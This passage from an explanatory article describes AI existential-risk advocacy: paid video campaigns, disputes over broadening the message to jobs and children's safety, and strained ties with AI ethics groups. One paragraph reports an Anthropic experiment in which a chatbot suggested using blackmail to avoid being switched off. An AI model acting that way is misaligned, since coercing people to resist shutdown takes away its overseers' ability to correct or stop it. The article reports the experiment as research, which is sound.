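x-risk groups had spent years trying to persuade officials and scientists. By 2026 they were also paying people who already had large audiences online. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. FLI has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

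The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen video makers for eight weeks. At least 60% of their posts during that time had to concern AI's effects on society, but they could cover jobs rather than extinction risk. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and has a mostly female audience on TikTok, covers AI mainly through its effect on work.

Sacks's charge fits these videos better than most of the community's work, because donors are paying to spread a message. But the video makers don't always believe its worst predictions. Hank Green, a science presenter who made a paid video with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

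The need for viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being switched off. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

### Should the message widen?

Older members of the community disagree about whether to campaign on jobs and children's safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes both sides. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children have the same underlying cause, which is that a few billionaires hold enormous power and answer to nobody. He expects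 Congress to pass an AI law and thinks it will reflect what the organised groups want.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering every concern about AI will drop extinction risk. He also thinks that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, may be poor policy and that a clumsy campaign could damage safety experts' credibility. For example, Congress might consider a bill that limits children's use of chatbots and also requires companies to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. If the industry agreed to the first part in exchange for removing the second, parents' groups would get most of what they wanted but MIRI would get almost nothing.

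McCoy's side can answer that there might be no bill at all without the parents. The 2025 vote supports this argument, since people who cared about children and states' rights defeated the ban on state AI laws for everyone. But blocking a law is easier than passing one, because allies can vote against the same clause for different reasons, while they have to agree on what a new law should contain.

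A larger movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the labs down. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but one attack can't show whether public campaigning makes violence more or less likely.

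Even MIRI, which for years cared little about persuading the public, has changed its approach. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest the next month.

### Did AI ethics researchers join?

A few AI ethics groups joined x-risk groups, at least formally. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration along with FLI and PauseAI. But its president, Merve Hickok, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the rival camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to support or oppose, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

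Curi names no AI ethics researcher among the speakers at the Assembly, and Gage found that the ethics camp had no political fund in the elections. One reason may be that ethics organisations have much less money than the donors behind Public First. The older quarrel between ethics researchers and the x-risk community probably contributed too.

Some of the new campaigners nevertheless sound like the ethicists. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship and grew up in India, complains that a small, uniform group can't find solutions that work for people like him. McCoy wants to put the people AI harms most at the centre of the movement, because they will fight hardest. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that the people most affected by AI should have a say in how companies build it.
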